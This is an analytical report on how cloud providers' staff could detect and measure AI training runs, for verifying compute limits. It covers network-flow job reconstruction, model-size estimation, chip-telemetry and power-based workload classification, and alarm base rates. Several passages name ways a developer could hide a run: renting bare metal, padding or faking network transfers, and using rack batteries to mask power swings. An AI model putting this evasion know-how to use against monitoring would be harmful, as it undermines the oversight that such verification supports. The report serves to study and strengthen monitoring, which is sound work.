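The job scheduler is a more direct source of information. CoreWeave offers a managed version of Slurm, a widely used scheduler. Researchers submit jobs to it and specify how many machines they need. Slurm normally records each job's name, user, start and end times, and nodes. The hyperscalers also sell close supervision. According to Google Cloud, its managed training clusters run health checks before and after each Slurm job. On Amazon's managed clusters, a monitoring program continuously checks the nodes, according to AWS's *Node Lifecycle and Labels*.

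CoreWeave does much less for customers who use neither its Slurm service nor its version of Kubernetes, a system that assigns programs to machines. For their nodes, it sets up the hardware, monitors the interconnect for faults, checks the cabling and tests the connections by hand every week. It records links that keep dropping out but doesn't automatically act on them. CoreWeave's staff would have a map of these customers' network but not a list of their jobs.

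CoreWeave calls even its managed clusters "bare metal" because they run without a hypervisor, the software that divides a machine into virtual machines. In the table below, the term applies only to machines on which the customer runs all the software. The entries draw on CoreWeave's and Google's descriptions of monitoring and on what Choukse and colleagues report about virtual machines. The rest follows from who controls each layer of software, and individual contracts may differ.

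| What staff could see | Bare metal | Virtual machines | Managed cluster |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine assignment | Which machines the customer has, and since when | The same, plus when each virtual machine starts and stops | The same, plus which machines each job uses |
| Job names and start times | No names; start times only by inference from power or network traffic | No names; start times only by inference | Usually both, though the customer chooses the names |
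| Utilisation | Power and network traffic, measured outside the machine | The same, plus processor load; detailed chip readings may need the customer's help | Chip and memory activity, and often how long the chips take to exchange results |
| Logs | Network equipment and hardware controllers | The same, plus the provider's own layer of software | The same, plus the scheduler; the training program's own output is customer content |
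| Failures | Broken links and power faults; other faults when the customer reports them | Host and network faults, and some chip faults | Most hardware faults, along with the jobs they interrupted |

A customer that wanted to hide a training run from the provider's staff would therefore have good reason to rent bare metal and use its own scheduler.

### Do smaller providers see more?

The staff of a GPU cloud may know their customers' work better than a hyperscaler's staff do, because they have fewer customers and specialise in AI. CoreWeave's support arrangements make this somewhat plausible. The company puts customers in direct contact with experts who help them find faults and speed up their jobs. It also offers an AI assistant that, it says, uses hardware and workload telemetry to answer engineers' questions about "cluster health, job behavior, incidents". CoreWeave describes one user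 of Mission Control as "a large AI lab training frontier-scale models", so somebody at the company knew that this customer was training models and roughly at what scale.

In 2025 CoreWeave bought Weights & Biases, which makes software that researchers use to track experiments. The software can record a run's settings and how the model's errors fall during training. If a customer stores these records on the company's servers, CoreWeave holds a detailed account of the run. But the records are customer content, and engineers aren't entitled to read them just because CoreWeave holds them.

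Other features of a small company limit what CoreWeave's employees can see. At the end of 2025 it had 2,189 employees and 43 data centres, or about 50 people per site, including sales staff and accountants. It leases most of its space and doesn't control how the landlords run the buildings, so a technician who notices a power swing may work for a landlord and know only that the tenant is CoreWeave. Automation further reduces the number of people who witness events. If software replaces a faulty node overnight, the company has a record of it but perhaps no employee who remembers it.

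CoreWeave's staff are also less independent than might be expected of cloud employees. In 2025, an employee who reported a training run under Microsoft's contract would have endangered two-thirds of CoreWeave's revenue, and the company pays its staff partly in shares. It requires them to sign confidentiality agreements, which the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would override for reports of prohibited training. Microsoft's employees have a similar conflict of interest, because Microsoft is both an investor in OpenAI and its supplier.

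Microsoft is much larger than CoreWeave, yet the Microsoft engineers who studied the power swings had a closer view of training than a CoreWeave engineer would have of a customer running its own software. This gives little reason to think that smaller providers see more. The type of service, and whether the two companies have a technical problem to solve together, probably matter more than size.

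### A familiar customer and an undeclared run

An engineer on a cluster Microsoft runs for OpenAI could know that a run belonged to OpenAI, that it was training, and roughly how much compute it used. But she would not know whether OpenAI had declared the run, because OpenAI would send its declaration to the authority and Microsoft would not need a copy to keep the cluster running.

An employee's familiarity with the customer might make a violation harder to notice. If a retailer that normally used 500 chips suddenly trained on 20,000, somebody would probably ask why. But on a cluster that Microsoft built for frontier training, an undeclared run would look much like the previous month's declared run.

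She might still have trouble matching the declaration to what she had seen. Suppose OpenAI declared two models at 6 × 10^25 operations each, and the power readings showed two periods of training of about that size. If the second period continued the training of the first model, the total would be 1.2 × 10^26, which is above the limit. A change in the rhythm of the power readings between the two periods would not prove that they were separate models, because developers may change the batch size or the number of chips partway through a run. Storage records might show that the second job began by loading a large file, but she would need the customer's help to learn which model the file contained. OpenAI could also have done part of the work on another company's cloud.

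She could check the dates and the number of chips with more confidence. Choukse and colleagues point out that power companies compare a site's planned and actual consumption every five to 15 minutes and may charge for large deviations. A provider therefore has a commercial reason to ask a large customer when its biggest jobs will start and stop. If Microsoft keeps such plans, inspectors could compare them with a declaration. For example, a declared run of one month would be hard to reconcile with a plan that reserved 100 megawatts for three months.

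## Huawei Cloud's reconstruction of training jobs from network traffic

A customer that rents bare metal and runs its own scheduler still sends its data through the provider's switches, the devices that connect the servers in a cluster. Since October 2024, Huawei Cloud has used its LLMPrism system to work out from this traffic which training jobs are running and how each one is progressing. Before that, its reliability engineers knew which machines a customer rented but not which jobs ran on them. When training slowed down, they couldn't easily tell which chips were working together or which chip was slowing the others.

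*LLMPrism* (Jiang, Ren and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that works entirely from outside the rented machines, so a provider could use it without help from the customer or access to the customer's software.

### From flow records to a timeline

LLMPrism collects copies of flow records at the switches. A flow is a transfer from one network card to another. Its record includes the two addresses, the time and the amount of data, but not the data itself, so encrypting the data would hide little from someone who reads only the records. Clusters designed for large models usually give each chip its own network card, so an address in the records normally corresponds to one chip.

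The program starts by putting chips that exchange data into the same group. If chip A sends data to chip B, and B sends data to chip C, all three go in the same group. Chips working on different jobs don't need to exchange data, so each group should contain only one job.

One job can still fall into several groups because of how engineers wire these clusters. *SkeletonHunter* (Liu, Qian and colleagues, 2025), a paper about a similar system at Alibaba Cloud, explains that the first chip in each server typically exchanges data over the network only with the first chips in other servers, the second chip only with the second chips, and so on. Data passes between chips in different positions inside a server, where the switches can't record it. A job on servers with eight chips each may therefore look like eight unrelated jobs.

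LLMPrism solves this by merging groups that occupy the same servers. Suppose it finds eight groups of 128 chips, and each group has one chip in each of the same 128 servers. The groups are almost certainly a single job with 1,024 chips. The method could presumably mistake two jobs for one if a customer split every server between them, but large jobs normally fill whole servers.

Once the program has found a job, it looks for the boundaries between training steps. Flows come in bursts, with a longer gap between the last flow of one step and the first flow of the next. The time from one of these longer gaps to the next is the length of a step.

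The sizes of the flows then help to distinguish the two main kinds of parallelism. In pipeline parallelism, a chip repeatedly passes on intermediate results of the same shape, so its flows tend to be the same size. In data parallelism, the chips combine their gradients (the calculated changes to the weights), which they usually send in several batches of different sizes. Once the program has identified which kind of data each pair of chips exchanges, it can reconstruct a timeline for each chip, with periods of calculation between the transfers. An engineer can compare the timelines to find a chip that always starts late or a slow connection.

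### How far the tests go

From one minute of traffic, Jiang and colleagues' system found 19 jobs among 2,880 GPUs, an average of about 150 GPUs per job. It correctly identified the parallelism in five jobs of 1,024 GPUs each. The reconstructed timelines were accurate to within 0.3%, which would be 60 milliseconds in a 20-second step.

The result about identifying training jobs is probably the most important one for a provider's staff. If the method works on a cluster of 40,000 chips, a network engineer could tell within minutes whether the customer was running one large job or 20 small ones, something a billing analyst can't do.

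The tests used jobs much smaller than frontier-scale training runs. At 34% utilisation, 1,024 H100s would need about nine years to perform 10^26 operations. A job with 38,000 chips should produce the same kinds of flow, but the switches would have to copy many more records. A large developer may also divide its model in less familiar ways.

Jiang and colleagues checked their results with internal tenants (customers within the company), who could show them what the jobs had done and had no obvious reason to disguise their work. A developer trying to hide a large run could send meaningless data during the gaps between steps, send it between two separate jobs to make them look like one, or pad its transfers to a uniform size. The published accuracy figures don't apply to a customer who tries these tricks, though they would use network capacity and probably slow the run.

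LLMPrism also assumes that the jobs it finds are training jobs. This is reasonable for finding faults on a platform built for training language models, but an inspector would first need evidence that the chips were not serving a model to users or running a scientific simulation.

### Alibaba's SkeletonHunter

Alibaba Cloud's engineers had a related problem. They run a service with more than 40,000 GPUs that handles about 2,000 jobs at a time. Customers train models in containers, which are isolated packages of software that share the provider's servers. Because the provider creates the containers, it already knows which chips belong to each job, but it can't see how the customer has divided the model among them.

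The engineers wanted this information so they could test only the network connections a job was using. In one job with 512 chips, a simple rule based on the wiring left 64 possible destinations for each chip, but each chip was using only nine of them.

Liu and colleagues infer how the model is divided among chips from the pattern of traffic through each network card. Chips that hold the same part of the model in different copies do the same work on different data, so their traffic rises and falls in the same way. Their program measures each card's throughput, converts the readings into frequencies, and sorts cards with similar patterns into groups of roughly equal size. The number of cards in a group equals the number of copies of the model. In the 512-chip job, each group has eight cards, so there are eight copies and each occupies 64 chips. Small delays between the groups show the order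 of the pipeline, because traffic bursts first at the chips with the earlier layers.

SkeletonHunter found 4,816 network failures between March and August 2024. About 98% of its alarms were correct, and it missed less than 1% of the failures the engineers knew of. These figures measure how well the system finds faults, so they are only indirect evidence that it maps jobs correctly, although a badly mistaken map would probably have made it test the wrong connections and miss more failures. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that the map may be wrong when a customer is only debugging software or uses a new kind of parallelism.

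Most of the jobs were small or short. More than half of the containers lasted less than an hour, and the longest ran for about 19 days. The largest jobs in the paper's chart of job sizes used 2,048 GPUs. Even 2,048 H100s running for 19 days at 34% utilisation would perform only about 1% of 10^26 operations. Liu and colleagues say that customers often debug on cheaper containers before moving to better ones for the actual training, so a long job on the best hardware is still more likely to be a serious run.

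A frontier developer would probably not use this service. Liu and colleagues write that professional customers can make full use of physical clusters, while containers suit ordinary users. SkeletonHunter also depends on a small program in a second container, which shares the network connection of the customer's container. A provider can't install that program on bare metal without the customer's consent. LLMPrism's records come from the switches, so it better indicates what a provider could learn about a customer that wants to keep the provider out.

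Liu and colleagues chose not to examine every packet. They say doing so would give the most accurate map, but would take a lot of computing power and might violate the privacy of customers sharing the network. They also ruled out changing the communication software inside customers' containers, for reasons of privacy, security and stability.

Companies that control the software on their own clusters can collect more detailed records. *Mycroft* (Deng, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes a system at ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, that adds measuring points to the software library chips use to exchange data. It records the name, time and size of each operation. *CCL-D* (Gu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a more recent system, tested for a year on a cluster of 4,000 GPUs, that also records the method the chips use to combine their results. It could usually identify the chip responsible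 for a slowdown or stoppage within six minutes. With these records, an engineer would have to guess much less about a model than with flow records alone. But the measurements come from inside the job, so a customer on bare metal would have to agree to them.

### Estimating the size of a model

The amount of data that chips exchange also depends on the size of the model. *Beyond Traffic Matrix* (2026), a paper on network design, explains that a model's structure and how it is split among chips determine which chips communicate and how much they send. An engineer could try to infer properties of the model from the traffic. The calculation below illustrates this with invented figures. Neither Jiang and colleagues nor Liu and colleagues tested this method.

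Suppose a job uses 32,768 chips, and the traffic patterns show 256 copies of the model. Each copy must occupy 128 chips, so the developer has cut the model into 128 slices. The 256 chips that hold the same slice have to add up their gradients after every step, often using a ring all-reduce, in which each chip sends data only to the next chip in a circle.

The chips first cut their gradients into 256 equal pieces. They pass pieces round the ring, and each chip adds its own values to the piece it receives before sending it on. After 255 transfers, every chip holds the complete sum for one piece. They then need another 255 transfers to distribute the finished pieces to everyone. With n chips in the ring, each chip therefore sends

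data sent = 2 × (n − 1) / n × size of its gradients

which is almost exactly twice the size of its gradients when n is 256.

If the flow records show that each chip sends 20 gigabytes in this way per step, its gradients take up about 10 gigabytes. Each weight has one gradient, so at two bytes per gradient, the chip has gradients for 5 billion weights. A model made of 128 slices of that size has 640 billion weights.

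Several of these assumptions could be wrong. *Characterizing the Scalability and Performance of Large-Scale AI Training Under Multi-Tenancy* (2026) compares five ways of dividing a training job, each with its own set of exchanges between chips. In one, each chip stores only part of the weights and fetches the rest when needed, which adds traffic. The table shows how this and other changes would affect the estimate if the measured 20 gigabytes stayed the same.

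| What the customer may be doing | What 20 gigabytes per chip would then mean |
|---|---|
| Each chip stores part of its slice and fetches the rest twice per step | About 430 billion weights, because there are three rounds of transfers where the ring needs two |
| The switches add up the gradients, so each chip sends its own only once | About 1.3 trillion weights |
| Each gradient takes up four bytes | 320 billion weights |
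| The chips combine their gradients twice per step | 320 billion weights |
| Part of the ring runs inside the servers, where the switches can't record it | More than 640 billion weights, by an unknown amount |
| The customer trains only some of the weights and leaves the others unchanged | 640 billion trained weights in a larger model |

The errors can also combine. If the chips fetched weights as in the first row and every number took four bytes, the model would have only about 210 billion weights. The plausible answers differ by a factor of six even before allowing for the last two rows. An engineer could use this method to distinguish a model with 10 billion weights from one with a trillion, but not to enforce a precise limit on model size.

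### From traffic to operations

Pipeline traffic might also let the engineer estimate the number of operations without assuming a utilisation figure. For every token, one stage of the pipeline sends the next a list of numbers, and the model's design fixes the length of this list, called the model's width. If the width is 16,384 and each number takes two bytes, each token adds about 33 kilobytes to the forward traffic between two stages.

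If each copy of the model sends 2 gigabytes forward between two stages in every step, it processes about 61,000 tokens per step, and the 256 copies together process nearly 16 million. A model with 640 billion weights would need about 6 × 10^19 operations per step, by the usual rule of six operations per weight per token. The training run would reach 10^26 operations after about 1.7 million steps, which would take 106 days at 5.5 seconds per step.

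This requires the engineer to guess the model's width and structure instead of its utilisation, and those guesses are not obviously better. If the true width were half as large, the same traffic would mean twice as many tokens. But the engineer can check the result against the speed of the hardware. In this example, 32,768 chips performing 6 × 10^19 operations every 5.5 seconds would be working at about 34% of an H100's 16-bit peak, which is plausible.

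The check would catch some serious mistakes. Many large models use only a fraction of their weights for each token. If the model in the example used one-sixteenth of its weights, equally busy chips would process 16 times as many tokens in the same time. An engineer who assumed that every token used all 640 billion weights would then calculate a speed more than five times the chips' peak. She would know that the assumption was wrong, but not what the correct fraction was. She could still use the upper bound from chip-hours.

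### What a network engineer could know

If a developer claimed to be training four models on 10,000 chips each, but the flow records showed all 40,000 chips exchanging gradients in every step, the claim would be false, or at least need explaining. The engineer could also give the job's start and end dates.

She would have a better chance of noticing that one job continued another. After a break, the developer might use a different number of chips or divide the model differently, which would change the rhythm of the traffic, but the estimated number of weights should stay about the same if the model is the same. A large change in the estimate would suggest a new model, unless the developer had changed how the chips combine their gradients. Similar estimates would be much weaker evidence that the model is the same, because a developer may train several models of the same design.

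Reinforcement learning is harder to measure, because the machines that generate the model's attempts at tasks may exchange little data with one another and receive new weights only occasionally. A program that groups chips by their traffic could miss that these machines belong to the same job as the ones that update the model. An engineer might then report a training job on 5,000 chips when another 20,000 were working on it.

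All of this depends on the provider collecting and storing the right records. A system for finding faults needs only recent traffic records, so its operators may delete older ones. Alibaba's program alerts the network team and automatically keeps new jobs off the affected machines, so staff have little reason to study a job that runs without trouble.

A frontier-scale run would rarely go long without a failure. Gu and colleagues cite 419 failures in 54 days when Meta trained its largest Llama 3 model on 16,000 GPUs, or nearly eight a day. At the same rate per chip, the job with 32,768 chips would fail about 16 times a day. Many of these failures would not involve the network, and software would handle others without human help, but over three months the same engineers would probably have to look at the job many times.

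An engineer could use flow records to learn a training run's size, step timing and duration in detail without learning what the model was for or whether the run was legal. Flow records contain none of the training data. Two models of the same design would produce nearly the same traffic even if one trained on English text and the other on DNA sequences, because their gradients would be the same size. The engineer also couldn't tell how capable the model had become, because a run that failed to learn anything useful could send just as much data as a successful one.

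## Experiments that recognise training from chip telemetry and power draw

Huawei Cloud's method of reconstructing jobs from network traffic assumes that they are training jobs. In 2026 several research groups tested whether readings from the chips or their power supply could identify a job as training. Researchers use the term workload classification for deciding from outside signs whether a job is training, inference or something else. Rahman and Tajdari cite the 2022 MIT Supercloud workload classification challenge as early evidence that such readings can distinguish AI from other computing.

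The best new results are above 95%, but the measured results all come from jobs that each ran on a single machine with at most eight GPUs. The only result for a whole data centre comes from a simulation.

### Readings the chips already produce

Every Nvidia GPU since the Pascal generation of 2016 can report how busy its processor and memory are, how much memory is in use, its power draw, temperature and clock speeds, and how much data enters and leaves it. Rahman and Tajdari recorded nine such readings once a second without measurably slowing the jobs. Their experiment is the closest of those from 2026 to what a provider already collects.

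The experiments covered 93 training workloads, 40 inference workloads and 19 others, such as scientific simulation, video rendering and cryptocurrency mining, though a table in the paper lists only 16 of these others. The 1,404 runs took about 117 GPU-hours on nine chip models, ranging from a laptop chip to Nvidia's B200. A program that had learned from some of the runs judged whether the chip was training in 30-second stretches of the other runs, and was right 98.2% of the time. It recognised 98.9% of the training stretches and wrongly flagged 3.06% of the rest as training.

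Accuracy hardly fell on unfamiliar workloads or hardware. It averaged 97.6% for undisguised workloads of a kind new to the program, and was at least 99.4% for undisguised workloads on a GPU model new to the program. A provider could therefore probably keep using such a program when new Nvidia chips arrived.

The program needs to track how the readings change over time because a single reading can mislead, although five seconds of data were nearly as good as 30. Rahman and Tajdari compared 286 ways of running non-training work on an H100 and found that 101 had the same balance of arithmetic and memory traffic as training. An engineer who glanced at a dashboard and saw heavy computation could easily mistake a busy inference service for a training run.

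The largest machine in the experiment had eight GPUs, and the largest model trained on it had 70 billion weights. Rahman and Tajdari expect training to remain distinctive on bigger clusters because the chips have to exchange so much data. They also point to an earlier study of Microsoft Azure's data centres, which found systematic differences in power use between training and inference. That makes the method plausible at larger scale, but it doesn't show how accurate the method would be on 38,000 chips. The experiment also left out two common cloud workloads, services that answer many users at once and large data-processing jobs, and it didn't cover Google's TPUs or Amazon's Trainium chips.

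Reinforcement learning is a more serious gap, because none of the experiment's groups of training jobs includes it. A program that examined a chip producing attempts at tasks for a reinforcement learning job would correctly report that the chip was running inference. But it would miss that the job was training, unless somebody also knew which other chips were working on the same job.

The provider's engineers normally have readings like these on a managed cluster but not on bare metal. Rahman and Tajdari assume that the provider controls the host machine, so their result applies mainly to managed clusters.

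A provider without access to the machine could still measure its power draw from outside. Rahman and Tajdari tried this on a desktop computer with an ordinary smart plug. When the work was undisguised, power at the wall rose almost watt for watt with the chip's own power reading, though with considerable scatter. The 98.2% figure depends on nine readings together, so it is little guide to how well power alone would do.

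In *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance*, Monfared, Ganji and colleagues (2026) looked for signs of use that don't depend on trusting the chip's counters. They found that changes in timing and in memory access delays can reveal patterns of use. However, it is easier to show that a chip is busy than to show that it is training. A provider would also have to run measuring software on the customer's machine, so its staff would not see these readings in their ordinary work.

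All of these methods become less reliable when a customer disguises its work.

### A probe on the power cable

In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) clamped a current probe around the power cables of a single H200. They made 930 five-second recordings at about 10 million readings a second. The recordings covered 17 language models with 4 to 21 billion weights, as well as 25 kinds of non-AI work, counting idling as one.

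The program sorted the recordings into training, inference and non-AI work with 97% accuracy when tested only on models it had not learned from. A program that labelled every recording "training" would have been 55% accurate, because slightly over half the recordings were of training.

The test was artificial in two ways that matter for a real cluster. The inference jobs only processed prompts, whereas a public service also generates answers. Gargiulo and Kulp also set up the training jobs so that each recording contained at least one complete weight update, the most distinctive part of training. On a large cluster, one training step can take longer than five seconds, so a five-second recording might miss the update.

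A later study, Kimpson's *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026), gives reason to doubt that the 97% would carry over to other recordings. Kimpson applied two versions of Gargiulo and Kulp's published program to new recordings from the same type of GPU. One version labelled all of the ordinary prompt reading as training, while the other did so only 2.4% of the time. The errors may be partly due to differences in how the two studies sampled and filtered the current, but a provider's equipment would differ too. Kimpson found nothing in how either version had learned that would have let a user predict the result.

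Provider staff would not have this signal, because a 10 MHz probe is laboratory equipment that somebody has to attach to the chip's cable. A slower instrument might do, since accuracy was still about 95% at 38,000 readings a second, but that is far faster than a rack meter. A data-centre technician could install such probes for an inspection, but would be unlikely to come across the evidence by chance.

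### The power of a whole data centre

A single meter on a building or a row of racks would be much easier to install than thousands of probes. In *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) asked whether such a meter could pick out the regular power swings of a training run. In five-minute stretches of simulated power data, their program found at least 96% of undisguised training runs, with false alarms in 1% of the stretches without a main training run. It performed this well even when the rhythm of the run drifted.

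Kimpson and colleagues had no measurements from a real data centre. Their model of training power comes from earlier work that used published descriptions of how data centres and GPUs behave. Its developers could not test it quantitatively, because companies keep measurements of whole facilities private. Kimpson and colleagues built the model of inference themselves and have not compared it with recordings. Measuring a single chip cannot replace measuring a whole facility. On one A100, an older Nvidia chip, the rhythm of training changed the power draw by only about 0.4%, because the chip had no others to wait for.

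The simulated data centre also favours the method, because one job takes nine-tenths of the peak power and eight small training and fine-tuning jobs share the rest. This is reasonably realistic for a cluster dedicated to one developer, but in a building with several large customers, the provider would need a meter on each customer's racks.

Rack meters are common, but many may be too slow. Kimpson and colleagues found that the meter must take at least two readings a second and average each over no more than half a second. With one reading a second, the program found only 33% of the runs. A meter that stores one-minute averages for the electricity bill would be useless for this. Microsoft's engineers evidently had faster readings for the work Choukse and colleagues described, and the safety system Choukse and colleagues recommend would presumably produce suitable data as a by-product.

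Even with a good meter, an engineer would learn only that something large was running and that its power draw rose and fell regularly. Kimpson and colleagues list several causes of this pattern other than training. A company might be testing a finished model on a long list of questions, or running servers that only process prompts. The power controls inside a chip can also produce a regular pattern. Conversely, the rack batteries that Choukse and colleagues recommend could hide a training run from a meter on the grid side of the batteries.

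The simulation covered jobs running at 0.5 to 1.5 steps a second, and the program searched a slightly wider range. Choukse and colleagues measured rates that, at the slow end, were one step every five seconds, which is outside the range searched. An engineer could extend the search to slower rates but would need to observe the job for longer.

### Power as a measure of computation

An observer cannot tell from the rhythm of a run's power draw whether it passed 10^26 operations. Every operation uses energy, but Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, found in tests on single A100s that total energy use is a poor guide to the number of operations.

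The energy used per operation varied by a factor of about 25, from 0.8 to 19.5 picojoules (trillionths of a joule), mostly because of the number format. Within 16-bit arithmetic it still varied from 1.1 to 2.2 picojoules, mainly because of the values the chip was multiplying. At those rates, 10^26 operations would use 31 to 61 gigawatt-hours, not counting cooling. An engineer who read 61 gigawatt-hours off the meter could not tell whether the customer had reached the 10^26-operation limit or done twice that many. The extremes come from artificial data, such as all zeros, so real training jobs would probably differ less.

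The paper estimates how much undeclared work a machine could do without its total energy use looking too high. It assumes that an inspector has a perfect power meter, has confirmed that the declared work ran and knows its number format. In the worst case, the amount of extra work lies between 0.41 and 1.16 times what the machine could do in the declared format over the same period. The lower figure comes from an actual run, which did that much extra work on no more energy than an honest run could have used. The upper figure is a calculated ceiling, which can exceed 1 because the extra work may use a faster number format.

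The ceiling falls to 0.34 if the inspector can also rerun the declared work on similar hardware and knows the clock speed of the original run. It reaches 0.059 only with further assumptions, including one about what kind of work the operator might be hiding. A provider's employee could seldom rerun the work, because the program is customer content.

Kimpson and colleagues don't extend these limits to a whole facility, where the operator can also choose how to spread the work among machines. The readings came from the chip's own energy counter, which offers more favourable conditions than an external meter that also picks up cooling and power-supply losses. Counting chip-hours therefore remains the safer way for a provider to set an upper bound.

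### Comparing the work with a declaration

Kimpson took a different approach to the H200 and its power cable. His program learned only from recordings of permitted work (reading prompts, generating answers and standing idle) and flagged whatever looked different, so it needed no examples of training. This is close to how Baker and colleagues want employees to compare a declaration with what they saw in the data centre.

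The 62 runs all used one small model of 168 million weights and produced 23.4 hours of recordings. The program flagged at least 99.9% of the five-second stretches that contained training. On a separate test day, Kimpson inserted short episodes of training, some only five seconds long, into permitted inference. The program detected all 188 scored episodes, typically within three seconds.

It also raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work, but the chip was idle for all but about half an hour of that time. A sample of inference this short is statistically compatible with up to six false alarms an hour. Even at one alarm per 8.8 hours, the staff of a cluster with 38,000 chips, each with its own probe, would receive more than 4,000 alarms an hour.

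An alarm from this program means only that the chip is doing something undeclared. During non-AI work that Kimpson had left out of the permitted list, the alarm was on 99.8% of the time. When he left out the recordings of prompt reading, which is legitimate inference, the program flagged all of it. The recordings also have to cover several days. In a side experiment, a reference made from about four minutes of one job flagged 29% of the same kind of work on other days.

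Missed training is harder to notice than false alarms. In one set-up that lacked some of the recordings, the program missed all 188 episodes and raised no alarm on permitted work either. Because a monitor that raises no alarms may be broken, Kimpson recommends testing it regularly with known training, including some that closely resembles permitted work.

No provider would normally have the signal. Besides the probe, its staff would need supervised recordings of everything the customer was allowed to run. A developer that starts new experiments every day could hardly supply these, so the method is better suited to a cluster that the customer has promised to use only for serving a few finished models.

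### Why most alarms could be false

Heim and colleagues warned that an error rate of 5% may be too high if every alarm goes to a regulator. Suppose, for example, that a provider hosts 1,000 large jobs that customers have declared to be something other than training, and 20 of them are really training runs. A test that is right 95% of the time about each kind of job would flag 19 of the 20 training runs, but also 5% of the other 980 jobs, which is 49. Only 19 of the 68 flags, or about 28%, would be correct.

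In general,

share of flags that are correct = p × d / (p × d + (1 − p) × f)

where p is the share of jobs that are undeclared training, d is the share of those that the test detects, and f is the share of other jobs that it flags by mistake. The table applies the formula to several cases. The second and third rows borrow error rates from the experiments, although those rates describe short stretches of data and not whole jobs.

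| Test | Undeclared runs among 1,000 jobs | Correct flags | False flags | Share correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% right on each kind of job | 20 | 19 | 49 | 28% |
| Chip readings, with the error rates of Rahman and Tajdari | 20 | 20 | 30 | 40% |
| Simulated building meter, 96% detection and 1% false alarms | 20 | 19 | 10 | 66% |
| 95% right on each kind of job | 2 | 2 | 50 | 4% |
| 95% right on each kind of job | 200 | 190 | 40 | 83% |

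In Rahman and Tajdari's experiment, more than 97% of the runs flagged as training were training. But 62% of all the runs were training, a far higher share than one would expect among jobs that customers had declared to be inference. If violations were rarer, a smaller share of flags would be correct, even if the test performed just as well on each kind of run.

Watching for longer helps with some errors. Over 90 days, a job produces about 259,000 stretches of 30 seconds. If the program's mistakes are scattered at random, it will flag about 3% of the stretches in an innocent job and 99% in a training run, so the two will be easy to tell apart. But the mistakes may be concentrated in particular jobs. One version of Gargiulo and Kulp's program misclassified prompt reading as training, and a service that mostly reads long prompts might look like training every day. More data of the same kind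 would then only make the engineer more confident in a wrong answer.

When an engineer at this provider sees one of the 68 flags, the chance that the job is an undeclared training run rises from 2% to 28%. She has good reason to look further, but if she accused the customer at once she would probably be wrong. A second positive result, from an equally accurate test whose errors were unrelated to those of the first, would raise the chance to 88%. Power readings from the same chips would not be independent in this way, because a job that draws power like a training run will look like one on both instruments. She would do better to ask a planner whether the customer had insisted on a single interconnect, or a network engineer whether thousands of the chips were exchanging data in step.

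She may also not know how common violations are, which she needs to know to calculate the 28%. The flag looks like strong evidence if she assumes one violation in five jobs, but almost worthless if she assumes one in 500. Colleagues who handle many customers would have a better idea of the rate than an engineer who looks after one cluster.

The absence of a flag is more informative. Of the 932 jobs that the test does not flag, only one is an undeclared training run, so staff could reasonably leave those jobs alone and check the other 68.

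Whom an employee tells should depend on how sure she is. Kimpson compares an alarm to an anomaly under nuclear safeguards, which leads inspectors to investigate but does not establish a violation. In that spirit, she would report the times, the chips and the readings, and that the job looked like training. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would protect her if she reported this in good faith, presumably even if the job turned out to be innocent. A public accusation on the same evidence would harm an innocent customer about seven times in ten. To find out whether the customer was innocent, somebody would probably have to ask it for an explanation or look at the program.

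## Microsoft's review of Unit 8200 and the rules on looking at customers' work

In August 2025, The Guardian's *‘A million calls an hour’* reported that Unit 8200, Israel's military surveillance agency, had been using Microsoft's Azure cloud since 2022 to store recordings of millions of phone calls a day by Palestinians in Gaza and the West Bank. Microsoft's terms forbid mass surveillance of civilians, so the company had to decide whether to look at the unit's work. It searched its own business records rather than opening the unit's files, which would have been the most direct check. On 25 September it disabled some of the unit's services.

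This case is a rare public example of a large provider investigating a powerful customer, though nobody in it was training a frontier model. It also gives some idea of what the provider's employees knew before the investigation.

### What the employees knew

The project began with a meeting in late 2021 between Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, and Yossi Sariel, then the unit's commander. Microsoft's notes of the meeting include the phrase "sensitive workloads" but apparently no mention of phone calls. Engineers from both organisations then worked together daily on a separate, specially secured area of Azure.

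The Guardian drew on leaked Microsoft documents and, with two partner outlets, interviewed 11 people from the company and Israeli intelligence. The documents suggest Microsoft's engineers understood that the data would include raw intelligence, some of it audio. Some staff in Israel also appear to have known what the unit hoped to achieve. One source thought this was easy to guess because the unit had told Microsoft that its own servers were full and that the files were audio. Some of the Microsoft employees had served in Unit 8200, which made the collaboration "much easier", according to an intelligence source in +972 Magazine's *Microsoft storing Israeli intelligence trove used to attack Palestinians*.

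Microsoft disputes much of this, saying it had no information about the kind of data the unit stored and had not known of any surveillance of civilians. The Israeli military said Microsoft had not worked with it on storing or processing data, which is hard to reconcile with what Microsoft later found in its own records.

If the Guardian's account is right, the employees learned about the project mainly by talking to the customer. They were solving a technical problem with the customer, like the Microsoft engineers who worked with OpenAI on power swings. *Business responsibility in the Israeli-Palestine conflict*, an analysis by the Institute for Human Rights and Business, cites an estimate of 19,000 hours of engineering support for Israeli intelligence units during the war. That is roughly ten engineers working full time for a year, though they presumably worked on other projects too.

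They would have learned much less from the storage figures alone. According to the leaked files, the Israeli military had 11,500 terabytes of data in the Netherlands by July 2025, which the Guardian equates to about 200 million hours of audio. This conversion assumes 128 kilobits a second, a common rate for music files. Phone calls need 64 kilobits a second or less, so the same space could hold at least twice as many hours. The total could also include no phone calls at all. Some of the data may have belonged to other military units, and GeekWire cites a later Guardian figure of up to 8,000 terabytes for the intercepted calls. The number of terabytes was reliable, as chip-hours on a bill are, but working out what it represented required an assumption.

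### The two reviews

Microsoft had already investigated its work for the Israeli military once. In May 2025 it announced that it and an outside firm had interviewed dozens of employees and read documents, and had found no evidence that anyone had used Azure or Microsoft's AI services to target or harm people in Gaza (Microsoft, 2025). The company added that it could not see how customers used its software on their own servers, or what the Israeli Defence Ministry did on clouds run by other companies.

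The interviews did not bring out what some employees apparently knew. IHRB concludes that the review cleared Microsoft partly because the best-informed employees disclosed the least. Davies and Abraham (2026) report in *Microsoft to tighten human rights measures after inquiry into Israel's use* that senior people at Microsoft also became concerned that some staff in Israel had not been fully open with headquarters. Some of the silence may have a more innocent explanation. The first review asked about harm to people in Gaza, and an engineer who knew only that the unit stored audio could honestly have said that she knew of none.

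Inspectors interviewing cloud staff about a training run could run into both problems. They would probably learn more by asking how many chips had worked together in March than by asking whether the customer had broken an agreement.

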